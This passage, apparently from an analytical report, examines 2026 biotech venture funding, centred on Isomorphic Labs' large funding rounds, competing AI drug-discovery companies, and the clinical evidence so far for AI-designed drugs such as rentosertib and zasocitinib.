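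Biotech funding recovered even without Isomorphic Labs. J.P. Morgan's worldwide total for the half-year was $16.3 billion, 18% higher than a year earlier and the most for a first half since 2022. BioCentury's *Seed and series A financing lagged biotech’s broader recovery in 1H26* (2026) found a similar rise of 22%. J.P. Morgan's total seems to leave out the $2.1 billion round, because Isomorphic Labs is based in London and the bank puts all British biopharma funding for the period at only $1.1 billion. The report's two examples of very large rounds are also much smaller, at $435 million and $330 million. Adding Isomorphic Labs' round would bring J.P. Morgan's total to $18.4 billion, above the first half of 2022 but still well short of 2021.

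The published totals for the half-year look inconsistent until one sees what each includes.

| Source | What it counts | Total | Number | Isomorphic Labs' $2.1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioPharma Dive | Companies backed by at least one of 26 venture firms | $9.1 billion | 68 companies | Included |
| J.P. Morgan | Biopharma companies worldwide | $16.3 billion | 235 rounds | Apparently left out |
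| Orrick | US life sciences companies | $14.9 billion | 633 deals | Outside its scope |

The last row comes from *A Quarterly Report on Financing Trends* (2026) by Orrick, a law firm that advises startups. Its average deal is only about $24 million, so it evidently includes many small financings that the others miss. Orrick also wrote that the capital invested had nearly tripled, but it was comparing the figure with that in its previous edition, not with the same months of 2025. None of the other counts shows growth close to that.

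The money reached fewer companies than before. J.P. Morgan counted 235 rounds in the first half of 2026, which put the year on course for about 470, down from 505 in 2025 and 803 in 2021. The average round had grown from about $56 million in 2021 to $69 million. HSBC Innovation Banking's *2026 Mid-Year Healthcare Venture Report* (2026) estimates that megarounds have supplied 58–60% of biopharma venture funding over the past three years. BioPharma Dive's figure of 76% is higher partly because of Isomorphic Labs and probably also because the 26 firms in its data tend to take part in bigger deals.

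AI companies raised a disproportionate share of the largest venture rounds. BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026) counted 14 rounds of $200 million or more, and seven went to companies that described AI as a core part of their strategy. Such companies made up only about 24% of the financings, so an AI company was about three times as likely as another biotech to raise that much. But the median AI round was smaller than the median for other biotechs, because many AI companies raised relatively little.

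### Why the money came back

The stock market influences venture investors. In the first half of 2026 the XBI, a fund that tracks American biotech shares, rose 30.2%, according to J.P. Morgan, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 9.3%. The XBI gained 71% over the eighteen months from January 2025.

Rising share prices reopened the market for new listings. Thirteen biotechs went public in the half-year and raised about $5 billion by J.P. Morgan's count, more than in any full year from 2022 to 2025. (BioPharma Dive put the sum at $4.5 billion.) Most were still trading above their offer price in July. Such listings can bring venture investors large gains. Parabilis Medicines, which is developing a drug for desmoid tumours, a rare growth in connective tissue, was valued at $920 million after raising $305 million in its last private round. Its listing in June valued it at $1.9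 billion and raised $670 million, a record for a biotech, and the shares rose another 58% on the first day.

Acquisitions also helped. BioPharma Dive counted 38 in the first half, the fastest pace in at least seven years, and four of them topped $10 billion. J.P. Morgan used a broader definition and counted 80, worth $96 billion upfront. AbbVie agreed to buy Apogee for $10.9 billion and GSK agreed to buy Nuvalent for $10.6 billion within two weeks of each other. Buyers were in a hurry because patents are about to expire on drugs with more than $230 billion in sales, according to TD Cowen figures that Blotnick cites. Buying a nearly finished drug is the quickest way to replace one that is losing its patent.

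This explains the general recovery much better than the Isomorphic Labs round. Eleven of the thirteen companies that listed had a drug in Phase 2 or later. Acquirers also pay mainly for well-advanced drugs. Since 2021, the largest pharmaceutical companies have paid a median of $3.7 billion upfront for a company with a drug in Phase 3, and $226 million for one still at the platform or discovery stage. Isomorphic Labs raised about nine times the latter amount in a single round, so its new shareholders are very unlikely to have been counting on a sale at the usual price for a platform company.

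### What held investors back

Ben Zercher, the PitchBook analyst, told BioPharma Dive that venture funding had stayed strong despite turmoil at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the threat of a US crackdown on investments in Chinese drugs.

The FDA's problem was heavy staff turnover. Drug companies plan trials years ahead around the evidence they expect the agency to require, and new officials may require something different. Zercher thought this was leading some investors to wait before deciding how much to invest, particularly in cell and gene therapies, which also faced closer regulatory scrutiny. Investors were also wary because Casgevy, the first approved treatment to use CRISPR gene editing, had sold disappointingly, and some trials of other therapies had shown worrying side effects. Companies in these fields had not shared in the recovery and were on pace to raise about $2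 billion in 2026, much as in most years since 2022.

Chinese drugs were a bigger part of the market. In the first half of 2026, large pharmaceutical companies signed ten licensing deals with Chinese biotechs for at least $50 million upfront each. By J.P. Morgan's count, those ten accounted for 42% of all big-pharma deals of that size and 68% of the upfront money. Venture investors have also been licensing Chinese drugs, on a smaller scale. They form a new Western company, license a drug that a Chinese biotech has partly developed, and pay for the remaining trials. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and sells data to the drug industry, calls this the NewCo model. The best-known example is Kailera, which licensed a set of obesity drugs from the Chinese company Hengrui, raised $1 billion privately in 2024 and 2025, and then raised $625 million when it listed in April 2026. Ollin's eye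 drug also came from China.

The practice appeals to investors because the drug already exists and there may even be results in patients. But American policymakers worry that it is weakening their country's industry, and IQVIA reported that legislation was being drafted. A strict law could cut off a supply of relatively advanced drugs, or strand companies that had already licensed one. It might also push some money back towards startups that invent their own molecules, though investors who wanted a nearly finished drug would not necessarily want an unproven idea instead.

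None of this affected Isomorphic Labs very directly. It designs its own molecules, so it did not depend on Chinese licences, and it had no drug in trials for the FDA to delay.

### The startups that missed out

Clinical-stage companies raised 42 of the rounds that BioPharma Dive counted in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of the total. The rest went to companies that had not yet begun clinical trials, including Isomorphic Labs.

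J.P. Morgan sorted the rounds by series. Companies raising Series B or later took in $11.5 billion, or 71% of the money, up from 62% in 2025. Seed and Series A companies took in $4.8 billion. The two groups had almost the same number of rounds, at 121 and 114, so the gap came from the size of the rounds. But a round's series is an imperfect guide to a company's maturity. Isomorphic Labs called its May round a Series B, although it had no drugs in trials. If J.P. Morgan had included that round, the "later-stage" share would have risen to 74%. BioPharma Dive's method, which looks at how far a company's main drug has progressed, better measures investors' appetite for risk.

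Fewer early-stage companies found investors, though those that did could still raise a respectable amount. In the first quarter, investors made 50 seed and Series A investments worth $2.3 billion, down from 60 worth $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Fierce Biotech's *Early-stage funding slumps toward post-pandemic low, piling more pressure on biotech startups* (2026). For the whole half-year, BioCentury counted the fewest seed and Series A rounds of any first half in a decade. They raised $4.4 billion, 15% less than a year before and 47% below the 2021 peak, but close to the totals for the first halves of 2019 and 2020 and more than double the figure for 2017.

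The smallest companies had the hardest time raising money. In Massachusetts, home to one of the world's largest clusters of biotech firms, venture funding rose 25% to almost $3.5 billion, but the average seed round shrank to $4.65 million, Wu reported, citing the state's industry association. Ashwin Singhania of EY told BioPharma Dive that seed money and funding for first-time founders were scarcer than five years earlier, and he connected this to the cuts at the NIH. Academic laboratories produce many of the discoveries that startups later develop, so a shortage of public research money followed by a shortage of seed money could mean fewer new drugs as much as a decade later.

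HSBC Innovation Banking was more optimistic. It wrote that traditional venture firms had become "risk-on" and were returning to preclinical deals, with smaller groups of investors and smaller cheques. This was plausible because in the previous eighteen months, buyers had acquired 19 venture-backed companies that were preclinical or in Phase 1, for a median of $1 billion upfront. If early companies can sell for that much, funds have less need to wait for late trials. But HSBC also noted that two outsized rounds explained the rise in money for first financings, so the rise is a poor sign of broader appetite. BioCentury and J.P. Morgan both found that early-stage rounds were scarce, so HSBC may have spotted the start of a change that had not yet reached many companies.

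Funding for platform companies showed no sign of recovery. J.P. Morgan put the median round for a company at the platform or discovery stage at $22 million, down from $37 million in 2025 and $45 million in 2021. This was the lowest median for any stage of development. Companies in Phase 3 raised a median of $73 million, the same as the year before.

### The round of 12 May

On 8 May, Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, that Isomorphic Labs was in advanced talks to raise more than $2 billion, with Thrive Capital leading and Alphabet taking part. The company confirmed the round on 12 May and gave the sum as $2.1 billion.

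Isomorphic Labs (2026) named seven investors in its press release. Thrive led the round, as it had in 2025, and Alphabet and GV also returned. The four new investors were MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI; Temasek, which the government of Singapore owns; CapitalG; and the UK Sovereign AI Fund, through which the British government backs AI companies. None of the four specialises in biotech. The expert firms that usually decide whether a drug startup gets funded, such as those on BioPharma Dive's list, are nearly absent from the round, with GV the main exception.

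Three of the new investors are owned or backed by governments, and Bloomberg singled out the support from sovereign wealth funds as the new feature of the round. State funds can often hold shares for longer than a venture fund's usual ten years, which suits Isomorphic Labs because a drug it began designing in 2026 might well not reach patients until the late 2030s. The British fund also had a domestic reason to invest, since the company is based in London.

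CapitalG is Alphabet's growth fund, not an outside backer, as R&D World pointed out, so Alphabet appears in the list three times, once directly and twice through its funds. Isomorphic Labs did not disclose how much each investor put in or how much of the company Alphabet owned afterwards. BioSpace still called Alphabet the parent company, and the press release quoted Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, before anyone else, which suggests Alphabet remained more than a passive shareholder.

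Without a breakdown by investor, we can't tell how much of the $2.1 billion reflects outside demand. An existing shareholder that wants to keep its percentage of a company has to buy the same percentage of the new shares. Suppose, for illustration, that Alphabet and its funds held 75% before the round. To stay at 75%, they would have had to invest nearly $1.6 billion, leaving about $525 million for Thrive and the state funds together. If they had instead bought only a tenth of the new shares, the others would have invested almost $1.9 billion. The announcement is compatible with either. Thrive's role as lead investor suggests that a substantial amount came from outside, since the lead usually negotiates the price and makes one of the larger investments, but it doesn't show how much.

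R&D World reported that Isomorphic Labs had raised about $2.6 billion in outside capital by then. The two announced rounds add up to $2.7 billion, but Alphabet took part in both, so investors unconnected to it must have contributed less than that.

Isomorphic Labs said it would spend the money on continuing to develop and use IsoDDE, expanding its set of drug programmes and moving them towards trials, and hiring specialists in AI, engineering, drug design and clinical work for its offices in London, Lausanne and Cambridge, Massachusetts. It did not say how it would divide the money or when the first trial would begin.

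The trial costs in the first section give an idea of how far $2.1 billion could go. At those averages, in 2013 dollars, and with a 52% chance of reaching Phase 2, the expected cost of starting one drug in Phase 1 and following it through Phase 2, if it gets that far, is:

$25 million + 0.52 × $59 million ≈ $56 million

At that price, $2.1 billion would pay for about 38 drugs, of which five or six would pass Phase 2 at average success rates. Prices have risen since 2013, so the real numbers would be lower, but still far more than most young companies could attempt. Isomorphic Labs had not announced a clinical candidate, so the round makes more sense as money for several years of computing, salaries and laboratory work, with enough left over to run a good number of early trials without going back to investors after each result.

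The company's executives presented the round as proof that their method worked. "Our drug design engine works," said Jaderberg, adding that it had found viable drug candidates with unprecedented speed. Hassabis said the company had shown its approach to be "fundamentally sound". The press release cited no molecule, target or measurement to support this, only the February report and the partnerships with drug companies. Thrive's decision to invest again is somewhat better evidence. It had been a shareholder for a year, presumably with access to unpublished results, and its founder, Joshua Kushner, said its conviction had deepened. But Thrive already owned shares, and a large new round tends to make existing shares look more valuable. Thrive also had to judge drug programmes that had not reached the stage at which most drugs fail.

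All seven investors took part again in November, when Isomorphic Labs described Alphabet's contribution as "significant" but again gave no figure.

### An exception with a precedent

The May round was about 95 times the median round for a platform company. It equalled 44% of the total J.P. Morgan recorded for seed and Series A companies worldwide in the half-year, and was nearly twice the bank's total for British biopharma. It was more than four times as large as the biggest ordinary rounds of the period, such as NewLimit's $435 million round for work on rejuvenating old cells and a $450 million round that HSBC recorded for a cancer company in Phase 3.

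Isomorphic Labs did fit the market's preferences in disease area and drug type. Its own programmes are in cancer and immunology, and companies in those two fields accounted for more than 40% of the rounds BioPharma Dive tracked. Investors also favoured small molecules and biologics, the two kinds of drug the company designs. But they wanted results in patients, and Isomorphic was at a much earlier stage and had not disclosed a molecule. Zercher told BioSpace that the company seemed to be operating outside the usual rules, partly because of its connection with Alphabet and DeepMind.

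BioCentury's *Isomorphic aims to scale new predictive AI model with $2.1B* (2026) ranked Isomorphic's $2.1 billion round as the second-largest biotech venture round in its database, behind the $3 billion that Altos Labs raised in 2022. BioSpace gave the same ranking but misleadingly described Altos as another AI-focused drug discovery company. Altos does use computation, but its central idea is that resetting some of the chemical marks that control a cell's genes could make old or damaged cells behave like young ones, and so reverse disease.

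The two companies were similar investments. Each had a broad scientific programme that might lead to many treatments, a Nobel laureate among its leading figures, and no drug in trials when it raised the money. BioPharma Dive classes Altos as a platform company, meaning one that explores new science broadly, and notes that much of the funding in that category came from two rounds, Altos's and a $1 billion round for Xaira Therapeutics, an AI drug company that launched in 2024. The typical platform company raises less than companies at any other stage, but a few have raised more than anyone else. An investor who thinks a method could produce dozens of drugs can justify almost any price for it. A company with one drug in Phase 3 may be a much safer bet, but that drug's sales limit what the company can be worth.

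Altos had less to show than Isomorphic Labs when it raised its money. It came out of secrecy in January 2022 with the $3 billion already committed, as the boom was ending. According to J.P. Morgan, quarterly venture funding fell from $11.5 billion at the start of that year to $6.1 billion in the spring. Isomorphic Labs was nearly five years old by May 2026, with published test scores and three large drug companies as partners.

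## July to October 2026: rival companies' funding and the trial results of AI-designed drugs

By September 2026, AI-enabled companies had raised five of the year's ten largest venture rounds in biopharma, according to Eluri (2026) in *Milestone Monday*, a column on the trade site Capsul News. Isomorphic Labs was one of the five. BioCentury had found the same proportion among the largest rounds of the first six months, so AI companies' share doesn't seem to have been growing.

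Venture investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, according to PitchBook figures in the Axios news article *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026).

### Rival companies and their backers

Chai Discovery, a San Francisco company that began in OpenAI's offices in 2024, announced a $400 million Series C on 14 July (Dotson, 2026, *Chai Discovery nabs $400M Series C as AI-designed antibodies reach Big Pharma*). The round tripled its valuation to $3.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Chai Discovery raises $400M as AI drug discovery booms*), which is high for a company with about 40 employees and no drugs of its own. Chai licenses its models to drug companies and builds custom versions trained on their data. Investors have long considered this a limited business, because drug companies pay modest sums for software and much more for a share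 in a drug. Chai's chief executive, Joshua Meier, thinks AI now adds enough value to change that.

Six drug companies signed with Chai in nine months, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The sixth was GSK, which signed on 9 October after a year of persuasion. Christopher Austin, a senior research executive at GSK, read Chai's paper on its second model in September 2025. Chai had designed antibodies from scratch for 52 targets, with at most 20 attempts per target, and the paper reported at least one that bound for about half of the targets. Austin found the result stunning but didn't believe it. GSK therefore chose its own targets, made and tested Chai's designs in its own laboratory, and found antibodies that bound to every target.

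That is better evidence than a benchmark score, because the customer picked the problems and ran the experiments. It is still only evidence about binding, and a molecule that binds well can fail later for many other reasons. Eli Lilly and Novartis, Isomorphic Labs' first two partners, both signed with Chai as well. Big drug companies can afford to try several suppliers at once, so a partnership with one of them doesn't mean that it considers that supplier the best.

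Index Ventures led Chai's round, and Sequoia, Kleiner Perkins, OpenAI and Thrive Capital joined it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI制药正在复刻大模型领域的竞争格局* (2026). Thrive had led both of Isomorphic Labs' rounds up to then, so it now owned part of two direct competitors. Its repeated investments in Isomorphic Labs may reflect confidence in AI drug design generally as much as a judgement that IsoDDE is ahead. According to the same article, Miles Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was about to leave to start an AI drug company and was discussing a $200 million round that would value it at $2 billion.

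Other companies raised smaller sums in the following months. Most of the dates and amounts below come from *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, a list by Dogum, the editor of the trade site Drug Discovery Online.

| Company | Date | Amount | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chai Discovery | 14 July | $400 million | Licenses models that design antibodies |
| Enveda | 23 September | $311 million | Searches plants and microbes for drugs |
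| Pathos AI | 23 October | $237 million | Uses AI agents to guide cancer drug development and choose patients |
| PsiThera | 10 November | $25 million | Designs pills for immune diseases |
| Boltz | 18 November | $110 million | Develops open models and sells services built on them |

Enveda had the most clinical experience. It had three drug candidates in human testing, for immune diseases and obesity, according to Wu (2026) in *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding*. But it raised only about a seventh of what Isomorphic Labs had raised in May, when Isomorphic had no candidates in human testing.

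Boltz grew out of the MIT project behind Boltz-2, the free model that did badly on antibodies in Isomorphic Labs' tests. Boltz nevertheless reported partnerships with six of the world's 20 largest drug companies, and said that paying customers' use of its models had grown fifty-fold since June. A company can evidently attract users and investors while giving its basic models away, which puts some pressure on companies that keep theirs secret.

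Specialist funds were also raising money. Dimension, a venture firm that invests where technology and biology meet, closed an $800 million fund on 21 July (Fidler, 2026, *Dimension restocks with $800M to capitalize on AI’s ‘rapid ascent’*). It is the firm's third fund since its public launch in 2023 and accounts for almost half of the $1.65 billion that Dimension manages. Such a fund invests over several years, so its closing shows that pension funds and other backers expected good opportunities to continue, whatever happened to prices in 2026.

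Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, had recently bought one of Dimension's 35 companies, giving Dimension a quick success. This was presumably Coefficient Bio, a secretive biotech startup for which Anthropic reportedly paid about $400 million in stock in April. Anthropic later bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy, which gave Anthropic its first drug programmes. OpenAI released a life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, during the year, and on 20 October it announced that it was buying Orchestra Bio, which will help OpenAI's agents connect scientific findings with decisions about drug development.

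These moves have both an upside and a downside for Isomorphic Labs' investors. They give a startup's backers another possible buyer, which may pay far more for a team and its methods than a drug company would. But they also bring in competitors with as much computing power as Alphabet can offer. *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026) listed OpenAI among the company's rivals.

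### The wider market after the summer

Biotech venture funding as a whole was less steady. After a quiet July and August, investors completed five megarounds in the first half of September, as many as in the previous two months combined, according to Babu (2026) in *Milestone Monday*. Enveda's round came just after this count.

Biopharma companies were also raising money on the stock market, where their US listings had brought in $8.89 billion for the year by 2 November. The average listing raised $306.6 million, the highest in seven years by *Milestone Monday*'s count. These figures imply 29 listings, compared with 107 in 2021. Isomorphic Labs' two private rounds raised $7.1 billion, about 80% of the total from those listings.

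The largest listing was still that of Parabilis, at $670 million. Its underwriters had an option that could have raised the total to $770 million (Boggs, *Parabilis takes top spot, pricing largest biopharma IPO at $670M*). The listing broke the record of $625 million that Kailera had set less than two months earlier. Without Parabilis and Kailera, the average falls to about $281 million. Kardigan, which develops heart drugs, raised $400 million later in June. It was the fourth biotech to raise at least that much in 2026, the most in any year since 2021 (Wu, 2026, *Kardigan extends biotech’s streak of big IPOs with $400M haul*).

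The mood in June was confident. "I wouldn't call it a blip" was the headline quotation in the report by Maddox (2026), in *‘I wouldn’t call it a blip’*, on the Kailera and Parabilis records. The autumn was less kind. By 19 October offerings were shrinking and many of the year's new shares had slipped below their offer price, Babu reported, whereas in July most had been above it. If J.P. Morgan's figures for the first half of the year are subtracted from the November total, the later listings raised an average of roughly $240 million, compared with about $385 million for the earlier ones. (The two sources may define a listing slightly differently.)

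Biotech was still doing better than almost every other industry. Seven of the nine companies that went public in the United States in October were in biopharma, according to Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market*. Windward Bio raised another $225 million in November. Some companies chose alternatives to an ordinary listing. Eluri reported that Mentari raised $490 million through a reverse merger, in which a private company combines with one that is already listed.

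The biotech market was cooler when Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in its second round than when it raised $2.1 billion in its first, though companies could still raise money. Rising enthusiasm for biotech in general therefore can't explain why the second round was more than twice as large.

### Rentosertib, the strictest example

Clinical evidence was arriving much more slowly than funding. By July 2025, 117 AI-enabled drug candidates from 63 companies had entered human trials, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, an anonymous website that keeps a sceptical tally. Very few had got beyond Phase 2. Companies may call a drug AI-discovered whether they used AI to find the target, design the molecule, or predict how the molecule would behave.

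Rentosertib counts as AI-designed under almost any definition, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both its target and its molecule. Insilico is testing it against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it. Rentosertib is a pill that blocks TNIK, a protein involved in the signals that lead to scarring.

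Insilico's Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to the review *Redefining drug discovery*. It randomly assigned them to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 people in each group. The trial mainly tested safety, and patients tolerated the drug well. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day, the highest daily dose, and fell by about 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Patients on that dose also reported that their coughing improved, according to the managed-care journal and news site AJMC.

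An increase is striking because people with this disease normally lose lung capacity every year. But with about 18 patients per group, a few who happened to do well could account for much of it, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. All the patients were in one country. The investigators called for longer trials in a larger and more varied group.

That trial began on 9 September, after Insilico announced a Phase 3 programme in July 2026. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the drug would be "the first and only of its kind" if it beat the standard treatment and changed the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, and Insilico has to recruit them first, so a result before 2028 looks unlikely.

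Insilico raised about $293 million when it listed in Hong Kong on 30 December 2025, after publishing the trial. Isomorphic Labs raised seven times as much in May 2026, when it had not yet tested a drug in people.

### Zasocitinib, the most advanced

Zasocitinib has much stronger trial results but is less clearly an AI-designed drug. It is a once-daily pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes thick, scaly patches of skin. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion upfront.

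Takeda compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two Phase 3 trials with well over a thousand patients in total. About 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin by week 16 on a doctor's overall assessment, according to RTTNews. Dermatologists also use a stricter score, PASI, which combines how much skin the disease affects with how severe it is. AJMC (2026) reported in July that 52% to 61% of patients on zasocitinib improved by at least 90% on this score, and about 25% to 33% had completely clear skin. More than 90% of those who responded kept the benefit through week 60. The most common side effects were colds, other nose and throat infections, and acne, and no new safety problems appeared through week 24, according to AJMC (2025).

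Until recently, only injected drugs cleared this much skin. Zasocitinib also outperformed Sotyktu, an approved pill that acts on the same protein, in Takeda's head-to-head trial, according to BioWorld's *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

People disagree about how much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The work began around 2016, years before AlphaFold 2, and the target was already well known. The simulations belong to the same family as the FEP calculations that Isomorphic Labs compared IsoDDE with. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computing binding accurately can help produce an excellent drug, at least when biologists already know the target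 matters, but little can be concluded from it about neural networks trained on protein structures.

If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many headlines will call it the first AI-designed drug. No AI-designed drug has been approved yet. AIAIAI.FYI, last checked on 18 November 2026, listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval, and *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* found none approved by the FDA or the European Medicines Agency as of 25 November.

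### Drugs that failed

One of the best-known disappointments came from Recursion, an American company that uses AI to analyse millions of images of cells. Its software picked out REC-994, an existing compound, as a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of fragile blood vessels in the brain can bleed. Recursion gave the drug or a placebo to 62 patients in a Phase 2 trial. The drug appeared safe, but the evidence that it worked was weak, and Recursion dropped it. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* links this result to a wider reorganisation of the company's programmes.

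Other failures had different causes. Exscientia, a British pioneer of AI drug design that later merged with Recursion, stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect. An earlier Exscientia molecule, DSP-1181, completed Phase 1 with a good safety record, but its developers discontinued it. *AI in Drug Discovery* also reports that BenevolentAI cut staff after its lead drug failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, but the drug did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

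In the most worrying case, Schrödinger, which sells FEP+, stopped developing its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. Schrödinger had some of the best tools in the world for calculating how tightly a molecule binds, but they did not prevent the deaths.

None of these drugs came from a model like IsoDDE, and most drugs fail whoever designs them, so these failures alone are weak evidence about the method. But most of these drugs seem to have failed because acting on the target did too little for patients, which a better model of binding would probably not have changed.

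### How the success rates compare

The most-cited analysis of multiple AI-discovered drugs is a 2024 study by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). It found that 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, and 21 of them had succeeded. The success rate in Phase 2 was lower, at about 40%. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, PitchBook later presented the same pattern and noted that AI-focused companies had completed just ten trials. These must be Phase 2 trials, since 24 molecules had finished Phase 1.

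The table also gives the range of true success rates compatible with each result, at the usual 95% confidence level, and the industry averages from the BIO study.

| Phase | AI-discovered molecules | Success rate | Compatible range | Industry average (BIO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | about 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 29% |

AI-discovered drugs succeeded in 21 of 24 Phase 1 attempts, too many to put down to luck. If each had the industry's 52% chance of success, a result at least that good would happen less than once in a thousand times. Their four successes in ten Phase 2 attempts could easily be luck, since ordinary drugs, with a 29% chance each, would do at least as well about a third of the time.

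Writers disagree about what the 40% Phase 2 success rate means, and ten trials are too few to show who is right. PitchBook considered it an improvement on an industry average of 29%. ProMarket, in its account of the BCG analysis, described 40% as the industry's ordinary rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a critical review, concluded that AI-discovered compounds move through trials at much the same rate as others.

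The Phase 1 result has a different weakness, because the two groups of drugs may not be comparable. Bender and colleagues argue in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where problems with safety or absorption are less likely. A molecule that resembles drugs already known to be safe should do well in Phase 1 whether or not AI designed it.

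The data also came largely from the companies' own announcements, and companies may announce successes more readily than failures. Each company decided for itself what to call AI-discovered. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* raises both problems and treats the Phase 1 finding as a hypothesis for further research, which seems fair. The gap is large enough that some of it may well be real, but the results from these 24 molecules can't show how much.

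IQVIA (2026) made a better-matched comparison in its annual report on research trends, comparing AI-enabled programmes at emerging biopharma companies with non-AI programmes at companies of the same size. Over the most recent three years, the AI-enabled programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase 1, and IQVIA called the benefit "tantalizing". This makes it more likely that the Phase 1 advantage is real, but suggests that it is smaller than BCG's figure. However, IQVIA reported the benefit in only one segment of the industry, and companies of the same size may not have chosen equally difficult targets.

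Suppose that both BCG rates held up, and that AI-discovered drugs then did as well as others in Phase 3 and regulatory review. The chance of approval for a drug entering Phase 1 would be:

0.875 × 0.40 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.18

That is more than double the usual 7.9%. If only the Phase 1 improvement is real, and the Phase 2 success rate stays at 28.9%, the overall rate is about 13%. Either rate would be valuable to a company with dozens of drugs, though more than four in five of them would still fail.

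### Why Phase 2 matters most

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reads the BCG figures as a sign that AI is good at producing well-behaved molecules but has not yet made the biology less uncertain. PitchBook suggested that better target selection might explain the high Phase 1 success rate, but this is less convincing because better targets should mainly improve Phase 2 results.

If every drug passed Phase 1 and nothing else changed, the chance of approval would rise from 7.9% to 15%, compared with 27% if every drug passed Phase 2 instead. Bender and colleagues reported a similar result in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026. They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different points in drug development, and found that improving success in trials had the greatest effect, especially around Phase 2.

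Most AI work is nevertheless on much earlier steps, especially finding molecules that bind. David Shaywitz, one of the paper's authors, explained why in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). AI does best when it has plenty of relevant data, a clear goal, and quick, reliable feedback. Predicting protein shapes met all three conditions, because experimenters had spent decades determining structures and evolution has reused the same folds across many species. Researchers have very little of this when they try to predict whether a drug will help a patient. An experiment on one type of cell at one dose may reveal almost nothing about a person, and a second laboratory may get a different result when it repeats the experiment.

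The paper called the evidence of clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". It also set a demanding standard for AI, which would have to bring an obvious increase in how many drugs the industry gets for its money. Shaywitz pointed out that genomics, engineered proteins and automated screening were all real advances, but none had done this.

This is a serious challenge to Isomorphic Labs, whose published results all concern structure and binding. Its best answer is that new pockets could make targets with strong genetic support druggable, but it has not yet shown that it is choosing such targets.

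Some venture investors share the doubts. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski that the biggest costs are in Phase 2 and Phase 3. He feared that AI would only do easy tasks there, such as statistics and paperwork, and not the slow work of setting up hundreds of trial sites and recruiting patients. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners was more hopeful and expected AI to disrupt the industry fundamentally, but only once there is much more data on cells and populations.

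Bruce Booth, an early-stage biotech investor who describes himself as a believer in AI for biology, raised another problem in October, which Pearlman (2026) summarised in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*. If AI makes good drug candidates cheap, companies will have many more of them, and all will need the same slow and expensive trials. Doubling the number of drugs that enter Phase 2 would double the number that fail there, unless the drugs were better. Phase 2 costs an average of $59 million per drug, and somebody has to pay for the extra failures. If the supply of money and patients doesn't grow, many candidates will have to wait.

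Isomorphic Labs is better placed than most for such a world because it can pay for its own trials. A startup with a promising molecule and $50 million might get stuck in the queue. If Booth is right, a company like Isomorphic has a reason to raise billions, even though designing molecules will become a less valuable skill.

### Isomorphic Labs' own trial dates

All of this concerns other companies' drugs, because Isomorphic Labs has no clinical results yet. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year, but the company started no trials that year. In January 2026 he said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026.

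On 2 November, with two months left in the year, Jaderberg told a Bloomberg conference in London that the company's drug work was still preclinical and that the company was in its "first innings", Dina reported. He also said, "Our hypothesis has been proven", and that the preclinical data was helping the company prepare for clinical development. When the company announced the $5 billion round two weeks later, it gave no new target date and promised only that it would have news in 2027.

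The 2026 target could technically still be met, but this was very unlikely. A first trial requires animal studies, a regulator's permission, a supply of the drug made to clinical standards and sites to run it, and the preparations usually take many months. A company about to give a volunteer the first dose in December would normally have done most of this by early November, and would have had strong reason to mention it while raising money.

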